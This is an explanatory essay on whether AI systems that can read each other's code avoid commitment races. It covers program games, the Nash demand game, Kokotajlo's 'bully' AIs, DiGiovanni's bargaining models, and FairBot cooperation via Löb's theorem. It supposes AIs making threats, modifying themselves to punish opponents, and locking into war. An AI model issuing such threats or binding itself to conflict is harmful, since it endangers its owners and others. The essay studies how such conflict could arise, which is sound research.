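# Whether AI systems that can read each other's code could avoid commitment races when bargaining over resources

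## Bargaining, commitments and programs that read programs

In a commitment race, each of two bargainers gains by binding itself to a demand before the other does, so both commit sooner than is good for them jointly. If their demands are incompatible, both lose. AI systems that can read each other's code might avoid such races when they bargain over resources, or they might still race and only see the conflict more clearly.

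### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AI systems, acting for different owners, must divide 100 units of some resource, such as computing time. Each names a demand, a whole number from 0 to 100. If the two demands sum to 100 or less, each AI gets what it demanded. If they sum to more, the talks fail and each AI ends at minus 50, because failure does harm beyond the lost resource, such as a lawsuit or a sabotaged data centre. The numbers in this 100-unit game are invented for illustration. The game is a version of the Nash demand game, in which failed talks usually leave both sides with nothing.

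The standard tool for such games is the Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines it as a prediction of every player's behaviour in which each player's strategy maximises its own expected payoff, given the predicted behaviour of the others. Demands of 60 and 40 are an equilibrium. If the first AI raised its demand to 61, the total would be 101 and its payoff would fall from 60 to minus 50; if it lowered its demand to 59, it would get 59. The second AI would also lose by changing its demand. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium too, as are 73 and 27, and even 100 and 0, since the AI with nothing would get minus 50 if it asked for 1. There are 101 such equilibria, one for each way of dividing 100 whole units. Demands that sum to less than 100 are not an equilibrium, because either AI could get more by asking for more. Demands that sum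 to more than 100 are not one either, because an AI facing a demand of 80, for example, does better to ask for 20 than to take minus 50.

An outcome is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off. All 101 splits are efficient, but demands of 40 and 40 are not, because they waste 20 units. Incompatible demands lead to conflict, which is so harmful that either AI would prefer any deal, even one that gave it nothing.

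The two AIs agree about what to avoid but disagree about where to settle. Equilibrium analysis does not help them much because, as Myerson points out, a game with many equilibria has no single rational prediction. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the partial answer that anything in the players' history or surroundings that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and therefore to play it. An even split is the obvious candidate in the 100-unit game, but it is less obvious if one AI's owner paid for most of the hardware. Each AI may then choose a demand that makes sense in the equilibrium it expects, while the other expects a different one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) calls this miscoordination. For example, if the first AI expects a 60–40 split and the second expects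 a 40–60 split, both demand 60, and their demands exceed the 100 units available.

If each AI may demand only 60 or 40, the game is almost the same as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. A driver does best by driving straight while the other swerves, and worst in a crash. (In the textbook version, a driver who swerves does slightly better if the other swerves too, whereas an AI that demands 40 gets 40 either way.) Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight, and a third in which both choose at random. In the 60-or-40 game, an AI is indifferent between its two demands when the other demands 60 with a probability p that satisfies 60(1 − p) − 50p = 40, so p = 2/11, or about 18%. If both AIs randomise with this probability, they end in conflict about 3% of the time, and each gets 40 on average, the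 same as it would get by always demanding 40.

The problem gets worse when conflict does little harm. In Myerson's version, two people each choose whether to claim or give up an asset worth 99, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In the random equilibrium, each claims it with probability 99%, so they fight about 98% of the time and gain nothing on average.

### The power to bind oneself

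A driver can win at Chicken by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states the general principle that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In its example, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer achieves little by saying he won't pay more than 16,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Paying 17,000 would then cost him 22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, the seller must choose between 16,000 and no sale.

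A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later actions. In the 100-unit game, an AI that has visibly bound itself to demand 80 leaves the other to choose between 20 and minus 50. For this to work, the restriction has to hold and the other side has to know about it, and people find both hard to arrange. Schelling notes that the seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released from the bet. He thought it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They improvise with reputations, legislatures that have gone home for the summer, or union members too angry to accept a compromise. Many of these commitments work by attaching a penalty to giving way. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, presents a formal model in which such a penalty is what allows players to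 hold to a demand.

Software could avoid this expense. A program that returns 80 whatever happens needs no penalty for conceding, because it contains no instruction to concede. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that devastating commitments would be much more feasible for advanced AI systems than for people, since an AI could "just alter the code", and that such systems could also make their commitments credible much more easily. He offers these as strong claims, vaguely stated and weakly held, and they rest on reasoning about future systems, not experiments. But an owner who can alter the code to create a commitment can usually alter it again to remove one, much as the third party could release Schelling's buyer. Code is credible only if the other side can check that this code, and no later version, will do the bargaining. Smart contracts, which are programs that run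 on a shared ledger such as the Ethereum blockchain, come closest to meeting that condition today. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) observes that they can also look at one another.

Schelling describes games in which a player gains nothing by fixing its action in advance and must instead commit to a rule for responding to the other player's action. A conditional commitment makes a party's action depend on what the other party has committed to. One example is "I demand 50 if you are bound to demand 50 or less, and 100 otherwise", which combines a promise with a threat. DiGiovanni and colleagues give two practical examples. A country could pass a climate bill that takes effect depending on the terms of other countries' bills, and a smart contract could carry out a transaction depending on what other contracts contain.

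### Program games

Conditional commitments that refer to each other can easily become circular, so theorists study them in a setting with exact rules. In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. DiGiovanni and colleagues start from an ordinary game, called the base game, in which players 1 and 2 have action sets A₁ and A₂ and payoff functions u₁ and u₂. Each player also has a set of programs, P₁ or P₂. A program in P₁ takes a program from P₂ as input and returns an action from A₁, and a program in P₂ does the reverse. Every program must halt and return an action, whichever opposing program it receives. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, they play the actions p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and player i receives uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

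The halting rule excludes some natural ideas, such as a program with the instruction "run the other program on my code, see what it demands, and demand whatever is left". This program returns 40 against a program that always returns 60, but it never returns anything against a copy of itself, because each copy has to run the other in an endless loop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) permits assigning a default action to any program that fails to halt, instead of banning such programs.

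Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write their agents in a few lines of Python, and find the outcome of a game by running each agent on the other's source code. The same can be done by hand for the 100-unit game, with two programs:

```
def FIRM(other):
    return 60

def READER(other):
    if other == FIRM.source:
        return 40
    return 50
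```

If AI 1's owner submits FIRM and AI 2's owner submits READER, FIRM receives the text of READER, ignores it and returns 60. READER receives the text of FIRM, finds that it matches the text in READER's second line, and returns 40. The demands sum to 100, so AI 1 gets 60 and AI 2 gets 40. If both owners submit READER, neither program finds a match, so both return 50 and each AI gets 50. If both owners submit FIRM, the demands sum to 120 and each AI ends at minus 50.

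| | AI 2 submits FIRM | AI 2 submits READER |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 submits FIRM** | −50, −50 | 60, 40 |
| **AI 1 submits READER** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is Chicken again, this time in its standard form. Although each program can read all of the other's code, the owners still have to choose between driving straight and swerving. Other programs would produce other tables, and a cleverer program than READER might reward FIRM less. READER also breaks easily. If someone adds a comment to FIRM that doesn't change what it does, the texts no longer match, so READER returns 50 and the total of 110 means conflict.

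Real systems seldom offer the access that the definition assumes. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use "program" broadly to cover software, the weights of an AI model (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), company bylaws and national constitutions, but they call full transparency a strong assumption. Outsiders can often query a deployed model but not see its weights, or know only which company built it.

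### When the reading takes place

The time at which the AIs read each other's code matters in every case, because the outcome of the 100-unit game depends on what each AI has read by the time each side commits. The assumption that they can read each other's code leaves that timing unspecified.

A party may read the other's program before choosing its own. If AI 2's owner knows that AI 1 has committed to FIRM, the best reply is any program that returns 40 against FIRM. If AI 1 has committed to demand 95, the best reply is a program that returns 5. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each party there knows the worst price the other would accept, the first firm offer ends the bargaining, because the other side can only accept or refuse it, and accepts. Nobody ends in conflict, but the first mover can make the split as lopsided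 as it likes, which gives both parties a reason to commit quickly.

In a program game, the owners submit their programs simultaneously, and only the programs read each other's code, as they run. The language-model experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also give each program its opponent's source code as an input. A program can react to what it finds, but its owner had to write the rule for reacting without having seen the other program, and so had to guess. Suppose an owner choosing between FIRM and READER believes with probability q that the other side will submit READER. FIRM then averages 60q − 50(1 − q), and READER averages 50q + 40(1 − q), so FIRM is the better choice when q is above 90%. If both owners are that confident, both will submit FIRM, and their programs will collide despite reading each other's code. In a repeated game where players can rewrite their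 programs between rounds, an owner can choose its next program after reading the code the other side used in the previous round.

AI systems can also read each other's code after both have committed to their demands. In another of Schelling's variations, the bargainers send letters, and an offer binds its sender once it is signed, before the other party receives it. If two letters cross in the post, both writers can end up committed to incompatible prices. The argument that AI systems would race rests largely on a similar possibility, that they will commit to incompatible demands before they learn of each other. If they read each other's code after that, each can see exactly why there will be no deal. Both would then like to undo their commitments, but different ways of undoing them lead to different splits, so they may be unable to cooperate even on undoing them, as Schelling warned of failed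 threats.

A player can choose to bring about this last situation even when the rules allow programs to read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues assume that players may always submit constant programs, which return the same action against every opponent. One such program, FIRM, receives the other side's code but does not use it, so its demand is fixed before any reading begins.

For Kokotajlo, "before" and "after" refer to the order in which the parties learn about each other and commit, which can differ from calendar order. An AI built in March can move second to an AI built in May if the older system learns what the newer one has committed to before making its own commitment.

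## Two AIs lock in demands before either has seen the other's

*The Commitment Races problem* makes the case for expecting AI systems to race. The argument concerns consequentialists, Kokotajlo's term for agents that choose their actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores history, so it treats even a threat created out of malice as just another fact about what will happen if it refuses.

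### Why each side wants to be first

Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and as cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. In the 100-unit game, a consequentialist AI gives in to a binding demand for 80, so an opponent that expects this has a strong incentive to make that demand.

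Reputation usually limits such behaviour. Kokotajlo writes that even a consequentialist child won't give a bully lunch money if doing so would invite much more bullying later. But reputation matters less when the stakes of a single encounter are very high. Repeated dealings don't guarantee protection either. He cites the folk theorem, a game theory result showing that a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, can be equilibria when the same players meet repeatedly.

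A commitment can influence only an agent that learns of it before making its own, which is why Kokotajlo counts "first" by the order of learning. An AI can learn about another by reading its code, watching what it does, or working out what a system of that kind would do. Thinking about an opponent for too long is therefore risky. Suppose an AI reasons about its opponent until it concludes that the opponent has committed to demanding 80. Its best reply is then to demand 20. If it had committed to demanding 50 earlier, and the opponent had learned of this in time, the opponent's best reply would have been to demand 50. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the other.

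The same AI also has a reason to wait, since a commitment made in ignorance may be a bad one. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or let the pot grow. Both gain if the game runs long, but each wants to be the one who ends it. Similarly, AIs would jointly benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing earlier.

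One objection is that an advanced AI would see the bad outcome coming, as human readers can, and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the AI will weigh the value of further thought, but the pressure to commit early means it may not yet be wise in the relevant ways when it commits. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He replies that software can bind itself easily, that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and that AIs may not believe they live among other powerful agents who will exploit any sign of weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly fights, especially under anarchy. Others suggest that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He says only that we should hope so but not count on it.

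These replies show that a race is possible, but not how likely it is. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is big. His argument also depends on a narrow definition of a consequentialist, so it applies less well to an AI with a policy of refusing unfair demands even when refusing leaves it worse off.

### Two ideas of fairness

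Early commitments can lead to disaster even when neither AI is trying to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later and learn about each other, they are locked into all-out war.

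Both solutions are rules for choosing a fair split. The Nash bargaining solution, which is different from the Nash equilibrium, is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get from conflict. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the ordinary 100-unit game, both rules give a 50–50 split because the two AIs are in identical positions.

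The rules give different divisions when the two AIs' positions differ. Kokotajlo gives no figures, but a variant of the 100-unit game can illustrate this. Suppose the second AI can use at most 50 units, and conflict leaves both AIs with nothing. If x is the first AI's share and y the second's, then x + y can be at most 100 and y at most 50. The boundary of what they can achieve runs from (0, 50) to (50, 50) and then to (100, 0). The Nash solution is (50, 50), where the product xy is largest, at 2,500. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so x/100 = y/50. Together with x + y = 100, this gives about (67, 33).

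Suppose the first AI has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and demands 67, while the second has bound itself to the Nash rule and demands 50. The demands sum to 117 and both AIs get nothing, although the first would have received 50 under the second's rule and the second would have received 33 under the first's. If the rules were swapped, the first AI would demand 50 and the second 33, so they would waste 17 units but would not fight. They clash only if each AI has adopted the rule that favours it. This is plausible, because an AI choosing between two respectable rules has an obvious motive to pick the one that gives it more.

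If these AIs could read each other's code before adopting a rule, they could notice the mismatch and settle on one rule, though they might still disagree about which. In Kokotajlo's story, they read the code after adopting their rules, so each AI learns only which rule the other will fight for.

### When verification takes time

In that story, years pass between commitment and meeting, but a much shorter gap is enough to cause a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. The agenda is for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has locked in, both may lock in 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

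The agenda gives no probabilities, so the timings here are invented. Suppose that each AI locks in a demand of 60 at some moment in a ten-day window, with every moment equally likely, and that verification takes one day. If one AI locks in more than a day before the other, the slower AI sees the demand and takes 40. Otherwise, their demands sum to 120 and both end at minus 50. The probability that two random moments in the window are more than a day apart is 0.9², or 81%, so the AIs clash 19% of the time. When they don't clash, one gets 60 and the other 40, an average of 50. Each AI's overall average is therefore 0.81 × 50 − 0.19 × 50 = 31.

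An AI facing such an opponent does better by locking in at the very start of the window than by choosing its own moment at random. It then clashes only if the opponent chooses the first day, which has a probability of 10%, so it averages 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 49. This is also better than refusing to lock in anything until it has verified the opponent's demand, which would get it 40 for certain.

The opponent can make the same calculation, so both have a reason to move earlier. If both choose when to lock in within the first five days instead of ten, the one-day delay is a fifth of the window, so clashes rise to 36% and the average falls to 14. If both lock in on the first day, they always clash.

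| Delay as a share of the window | Clashes when both choose at random | Average when both choose at random | Average from locking in at once against a random opponent | Payoff from waiting to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 48 | 59 | 40 |
| 10% | 19% | 31 | 49 | 40 |
| 20% | 36% | 14 | 38 | 40 |

Code that another AI can quickly read and check would shorten the delay. With a delay of 1% of the window, clashes almost disappear. But the clash rate depends on the delay as a share of the window, so two AIs that verify ten times faster and also commit ten times sooner are no safer. Faster verification also increases the incentive to commit early, because an AI that locks in at once against a random opponent averages 59 instead of 49.

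Locking in at once is better than waiting only if the delay is less than 2/11 of the window, or about 18%. When the delay is a fifth of the window, locking in at once averages 38, which is less than the 40 an AI can get by waiting. The 2/11 threshold is also the probability at which an AI in the 60-or-40 game was indifferent between its two demands. An AI that expects the other to commit very early does better to wait and take what is left.

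### Locking in or waiting

A game where timing doesn't matter makes it easier to see whether a race must end badly. Each AI either locks in a demand D above 50 or waits, without seeing the other's choice. If one locks in and the other waits, the first gets D and the second gets 100 − D. If both wait, they split the resource evenly. If both lock in, each loses 50.

Like Chicken, the game has two equilibria in which one AI gives way to the other, and a third that treats them alike. In the third, each locks in with some probability p that leaves the other indifferent between its options:

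D(1 − p) − 50p = (100 − D)p + 50(1 − p)

The left side is the average payoff from locking in, and the right side is the average payoff from waiting. The solution is p = (D − 50)/100. When D is 60, each AI locks in 10% of the time, so they conflict 1% of the time and each averages 49, almost as much as an even split. When D is 90, each locks in 40% of the time, so they conflict 16% of the time and the average falls to 34.

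So the risk of conflict depends heavily on the size of the demand. An AI that has decided to lock in does best to demand all 100 units, because a waiting AI would rather take nothing than end up with minus 50 from a conflict. At D = 100, each AI locks in half the time, conflict occurs 25% of the time, and each AI averages 25.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes similar extremes in related economic models. In 2004 Güth and colleagues gave players in the Nash demand game the option to wait, and found two equilibria in which one player receives almost everything. In 2008 Ellingsen and Miettinen studied a version in which attempts to commit can fail by chance, and found a single equilibrium, in which both players try to commit to demanding everything. When an impasse leaves both players with nothing, a player facing a demand for everything risks nothing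 by making the same demand.

People in a laboratory were much less aggressive. Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had them divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In one version of the game, both members of a pair could commit at the same time to a minimum share, with no way to take it back. If their commitments were incompatible, the player who would otherwise have proposed the split got 2 euros and the other got nothing. Under standard theory, which the economists refined to give a single prediction, the proposer would make no commitment and the other player would claim 10 euros. Nobody in the second role claimed 10. Players in both roles mostly committed to 6, and in the late rounds the pairs wasted almost nothing.

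The students might easily have disagreed about what was fair, as Kokotajlo's AIs do. An equal split of the total gives each player 6 euros, but the proposer was sure of 2 euros anyway, and splitting the rest equally gives 7 and 5. A proposer holding out for 7 could not have agreed with a partner holding out for 6. The students settled on the simpler rule of splitting the total equally, perhaps because they shared a culture and could learn over many rounds what others expected. Two AIs from different developers may have neither advantage when they meet for a single high-stakes negotiation.

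The equilibrium figures also assume that each AI knows how likely the other is to lock in, but without such experience, the AIs may misjudge this. Suppose D is 90 and each AI believes that the other locks in with a probability of 30%, when the equilibrium figure is 40%. Locking in then seems worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 50 = 48, and waiting only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 38, so both lock in and conflict is certain. If both instead overestimate the probability that the other locks in, both wait and get 50. But the two kinds of error do not cancel out. If each AI is equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the other, both lock in 25% of the time, compared with only 1% in equilibrium when D is 60.

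In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni doubts several reasons for thinking that advanced AIs would be too well informed to make such mistakes. One reason is that AIs could learn about each other from past behaviour. He replies that it is unclear how to extrapolate from that record, because it may come from dealings with much lower stakes and the other AI will have revised its beliefs about opponents since then. Another is that rational agents could predict each other by introspection. He thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, with accurate prediction only inside a cluster. A third is that agents do play equilibria in practice. He answers that people routinely depart from them even in games far simpler than a contest of conditional commitments. DiGiovanni presents these arguments as grounds for doubting equilibrium predictions. They concern plausibility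 and include no data on AI systems, so they don't show how often AIs would misjudge each other.

### "I withdraw if you have committed too"

AIs that can make conditional commitments seem to have an easy remedy. Each could lock in a demand of 60 that it withdraws if the other AI has locked in an incompatible demand. Two such AIs would discover the clash, withdraw their demands and split the resource evenly, however long verification took.

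DiGiovanni raises this possibility in the agenda but says it would not necessarily solve the problem, because an AI might expect others who see the clause to exploit it by making high demands, and so might keep its unconditional commitment. The 100-unit game supports this. Suppose a program withdraws whenever there is a clash, then takes 50 if the other program has also withdrawn, or whatever is left if it hasn't. Against this program, an unconditional demand for 60 gets 60, and a demand for 100 gets everything. If both programs make unconditional demands like these, they still end up in conflict.

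These payoffs are the same as those of locking in and waiting, with the withdrawing program in place of the AI that waits, so the earlier calculation still applies. If the unconditional demand is 90, each AI omits the clause with a probability of 40%, and they still end in conflict 16% of the time. The clause prevents conflicts caused by timing when both AIs adopt it, but an AI that expects the other to adopt it does better without it. A more guarded clause could yield to a demand for 60 but not to anything higher. A demand for 90 would then lead to conflict, so an AI would have no reason to make it, but a demand for 60 would still succeed.

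Two sides with incompatible demands can also reach agreement if their commitments expire. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014) models negotiators whose commitments lapse at random and who can then make new ones. They begin with incompatible offers, and each holds out until one side's commitment lapses and they reach agreement. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms become. Holding out delays agreement in this model but does not lead to war. Several other models that Chlaß and Miettinen survey let negotiators back down by accepting a penalty that both sides know. Bargaining then has an efficient outcome, and commitment typically affects only who gets how much. Code that can never lapse or back down is the most credible kind, but it allows neither of these ways to reach agreement.

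The parties might also be able to make a clash less damaging. A reader's comment under *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post from 2026, imagines two parties that have each committed to 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each party's final share r must then satisfy r = 49 − 0.5(51 − r), so r is 47. Each party loses a few points, but they avoid disaster. The extra penalty is meant to discourage gambling. If each party only cut the other back to 49%, a party could commit to 70% in the hope of meeting a timid opponent, and would lose nothing if it met a firm one. But the losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more. Under the same rule, two commitments to 60% would leave each party with only 20%.

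*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, first claimed that an AI could easily resist being influenced by another AI's commitments simply by not simulating the other AI until it had made its own. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and narrowed the claim to say that the proposed solution stops a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster. Avoiding simulation protects an AI from pressure, but it also prevents the AI from knowing whether its demand will conflict with the other's.

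### A model of bargaining before the programs are known

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes such choices about what to learn, and when, in a general framework. He starts from program games but drops the rule that players submit their programs simultaneously. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, interact before and after a time T, the first moment when both know the single program each has committed to. He clarified in a July 2026 edit that T depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, and need not be an outside deadline.

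Before T, an agent can commit to constraints on its program, such as never accepting less than 50%, and try to communicate them, possibly with a lag. It can also open or close information channels, such as a server run by a trusted third party, through which it would learn of the other's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments. After T, the programs exchange demands and specify what each agent will do if bargaining fails. The agents split the resource if their demands are compatible. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each follows its specified policy, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict.

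The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out most effects of reputation. It also leaves out strategic choices by the AIs' developers. DiGiovanni acknowledges that these simplifications are not trivial. But the agents don't need to maximise expected utility, verify each other's source code or keep the same abilities over time, and they may commit in stages. They also don't need to have accurate beliefs about each other before T or reach any equilibrium.

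An agent in this model may choose not to see the other's commitment. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet credibly commit to. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects Alice to learn of it and adapt. Alice can show him that his commitment wouldn't influence her by closing her channel until her program is ready. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same, and then both would choose without knowing what the other had chosen.

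In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains more fully how conflict can arise. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice's program might demand more if Bob has looked, because looking suggests that he plans to adapt to whatever he finds. If she can't write that condition into her program, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he opens the file.

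An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead Bob to choose blindly. Suppose he expects Alice's program to demand 70 if he looks, which would leave him 30. If he doesn't look, he expects a 95% chance that it demands 50 and a 5% chance that it demands 60. Committing to 50 without looking gets him 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 45 on average, so he accepts a 5% risk of conflict that he could have avoided. He could also commit blindly to 40, which would be safe but would get him less on average. If Alice reasons the same way about looking at his program, neither looks.

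Visible code is part of the difficulty, because Alice can set her trap only if someone can observe whether Bob has read her program. Reading it would be less risky for Bob if he could do so without leaving a trace, or if Alice had already fixed a demand that didn't depend on whether he looked. Bob can't avoid the trap by using a program that lowers his demand when it detects a clash, because Alice's program can also check for that feature and demand more if it finds it.

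DiGiovanni also considers whether the two could coordinate without communicating. If Alice and Bob made decisions in sufficiently similar ways, each might treat its own choice as settling the other's, and both might choose a fair demand. He doubts that they would be similar enough. Two AIs could share a decision theory (a general principle for choosing between actions) and still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take in their calculations. Alice might arrive at 60 as the fair demand while Bob, using the same theory, arrived at 50. DiGiovanni concludes only that such agents' abilities don't guarantee that they will avoid conflict, not that conflict between them is inevitable or rational.

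## The Prisoner's Dilemma with visible source code

The idea that similar reasoners could coordinate without communicating goes back at least to the 1960s, when Rapoport applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Rapoport thought that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) starts from this argument, but its players are programs that can check each other's source code rather than assume they have similar minds.

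### Why defection wins when code is hidden

Suppose each of two AIs has an hour of computing time that is worth 1 to itself and 2 to the other. Each can give its hour to the other (cooperate, or C) or keep it (defect, or D), and they choose simultaneously. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses these payoffs.

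| | AI 2 cooperates | AI 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **AI 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An AI facing a cooperator gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other AI does, although it lowers the other AI's payoff by 2. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both AIs would prefer mutual cooperation.

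The unconditional commitments that win in Chicken don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one AI visibly binds itself to cooperate, the other does best to defect, and the first gets 0. If it binds itself to defect, both get 1, as they would have without the commitment. An AI can gain only from a conditional commitment, roughly "I cooperate if your code shows that you will". Theorists have found several ways for a program to check that condition.

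### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest check compares texts:

```
def COPY(other):
    if other == COPY.source:
        return C
    return D
```

McAfee and Howard described programs of this kind in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz reintroduced the idea in 2004, when he defined program equilibrium. Later papers call the program CliqueBot or IsMeBot. A program can contain its own full text through quining, a standard programming trick. COPY compares the two texts without running the other program, so it always halts.

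If both owners submit COPY, both programs cooperate and each AI gets 2. If one owner switches to any other program, COPY finds a different text and defects, so the new program gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither owner gains by switching, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. COPY also never cooperates with a defector, which Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable.

Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium when the code is visible, because no program can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two fixed actions form an equilibrium of the ordinary game, two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

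Like READER, COPY depends on exact text, so a comment added to one copy makes both programs defect. Critch notes that the same happens if one owner writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to write it beforehand and include only programs that would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to incompatible cliques at war.

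In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a failed match lowers each AI's payoff by 1, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The loss can be much larger in a bargaining game, where an AI may punish a wrong text by demanding everything.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A more flexible program would cooperate with any program that will cooperate with it, however its owner wrote it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof about the other program's behaviour:

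```
def FAIR(other):
    if proof_search(k, "other cooperates with FAIR"):
        return C
    return D
```

Here k is the length, in characters, of the longest proof the program will consider. In the version by Critch and colleagues, the program goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. There are finitely many such strings, so the search always ends.

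FAIR cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such proof exists for a program that will defect, so FAIR defects against it.

Two copies of FAIR cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This outcome is much harder to predict, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must run out and both programs defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

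The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any statement φ, let □φ be the statement "S has a proof of φ", which mathematicians can express within S by encoding proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

A sound system S can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This restriction may seem surprising, since the formula only says that φ is true if S can prove it, but it follows from Löb's theorem. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. If S could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", Löb's theorem would imply that S proves the Riemann hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis were false, S would then prove a false statement.

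The proof of the theorem relies on a statement that refers to itself. In outline:

1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". A standard result, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that such a statement exists.
2. Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then S proves "if ψ has a proof, then φ". S can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves "ψ has a proof". Together, these give a proof of φ.
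3. By assumption, S proves that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. So if ψ has a proof, φ is true. But this is exactly what ψ states, and S can carry out all of this reasoning, so S has proved ψ.
4. Since ψ has a proof, φ follows by step 3.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two versions of FairBot that may have different code. Their basic version has no limit on proof length. Let A be the statement "the first program cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second program cooperates with the first". The argument then runs as follows:

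1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A. The second cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. Both facts follow from the code.
2. Therefore, if both A and B have proofs, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

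Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument works even if the two programs have different text. Barasz and colleagues show that they can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. LENIENT, the mirror image of FAIR, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

 

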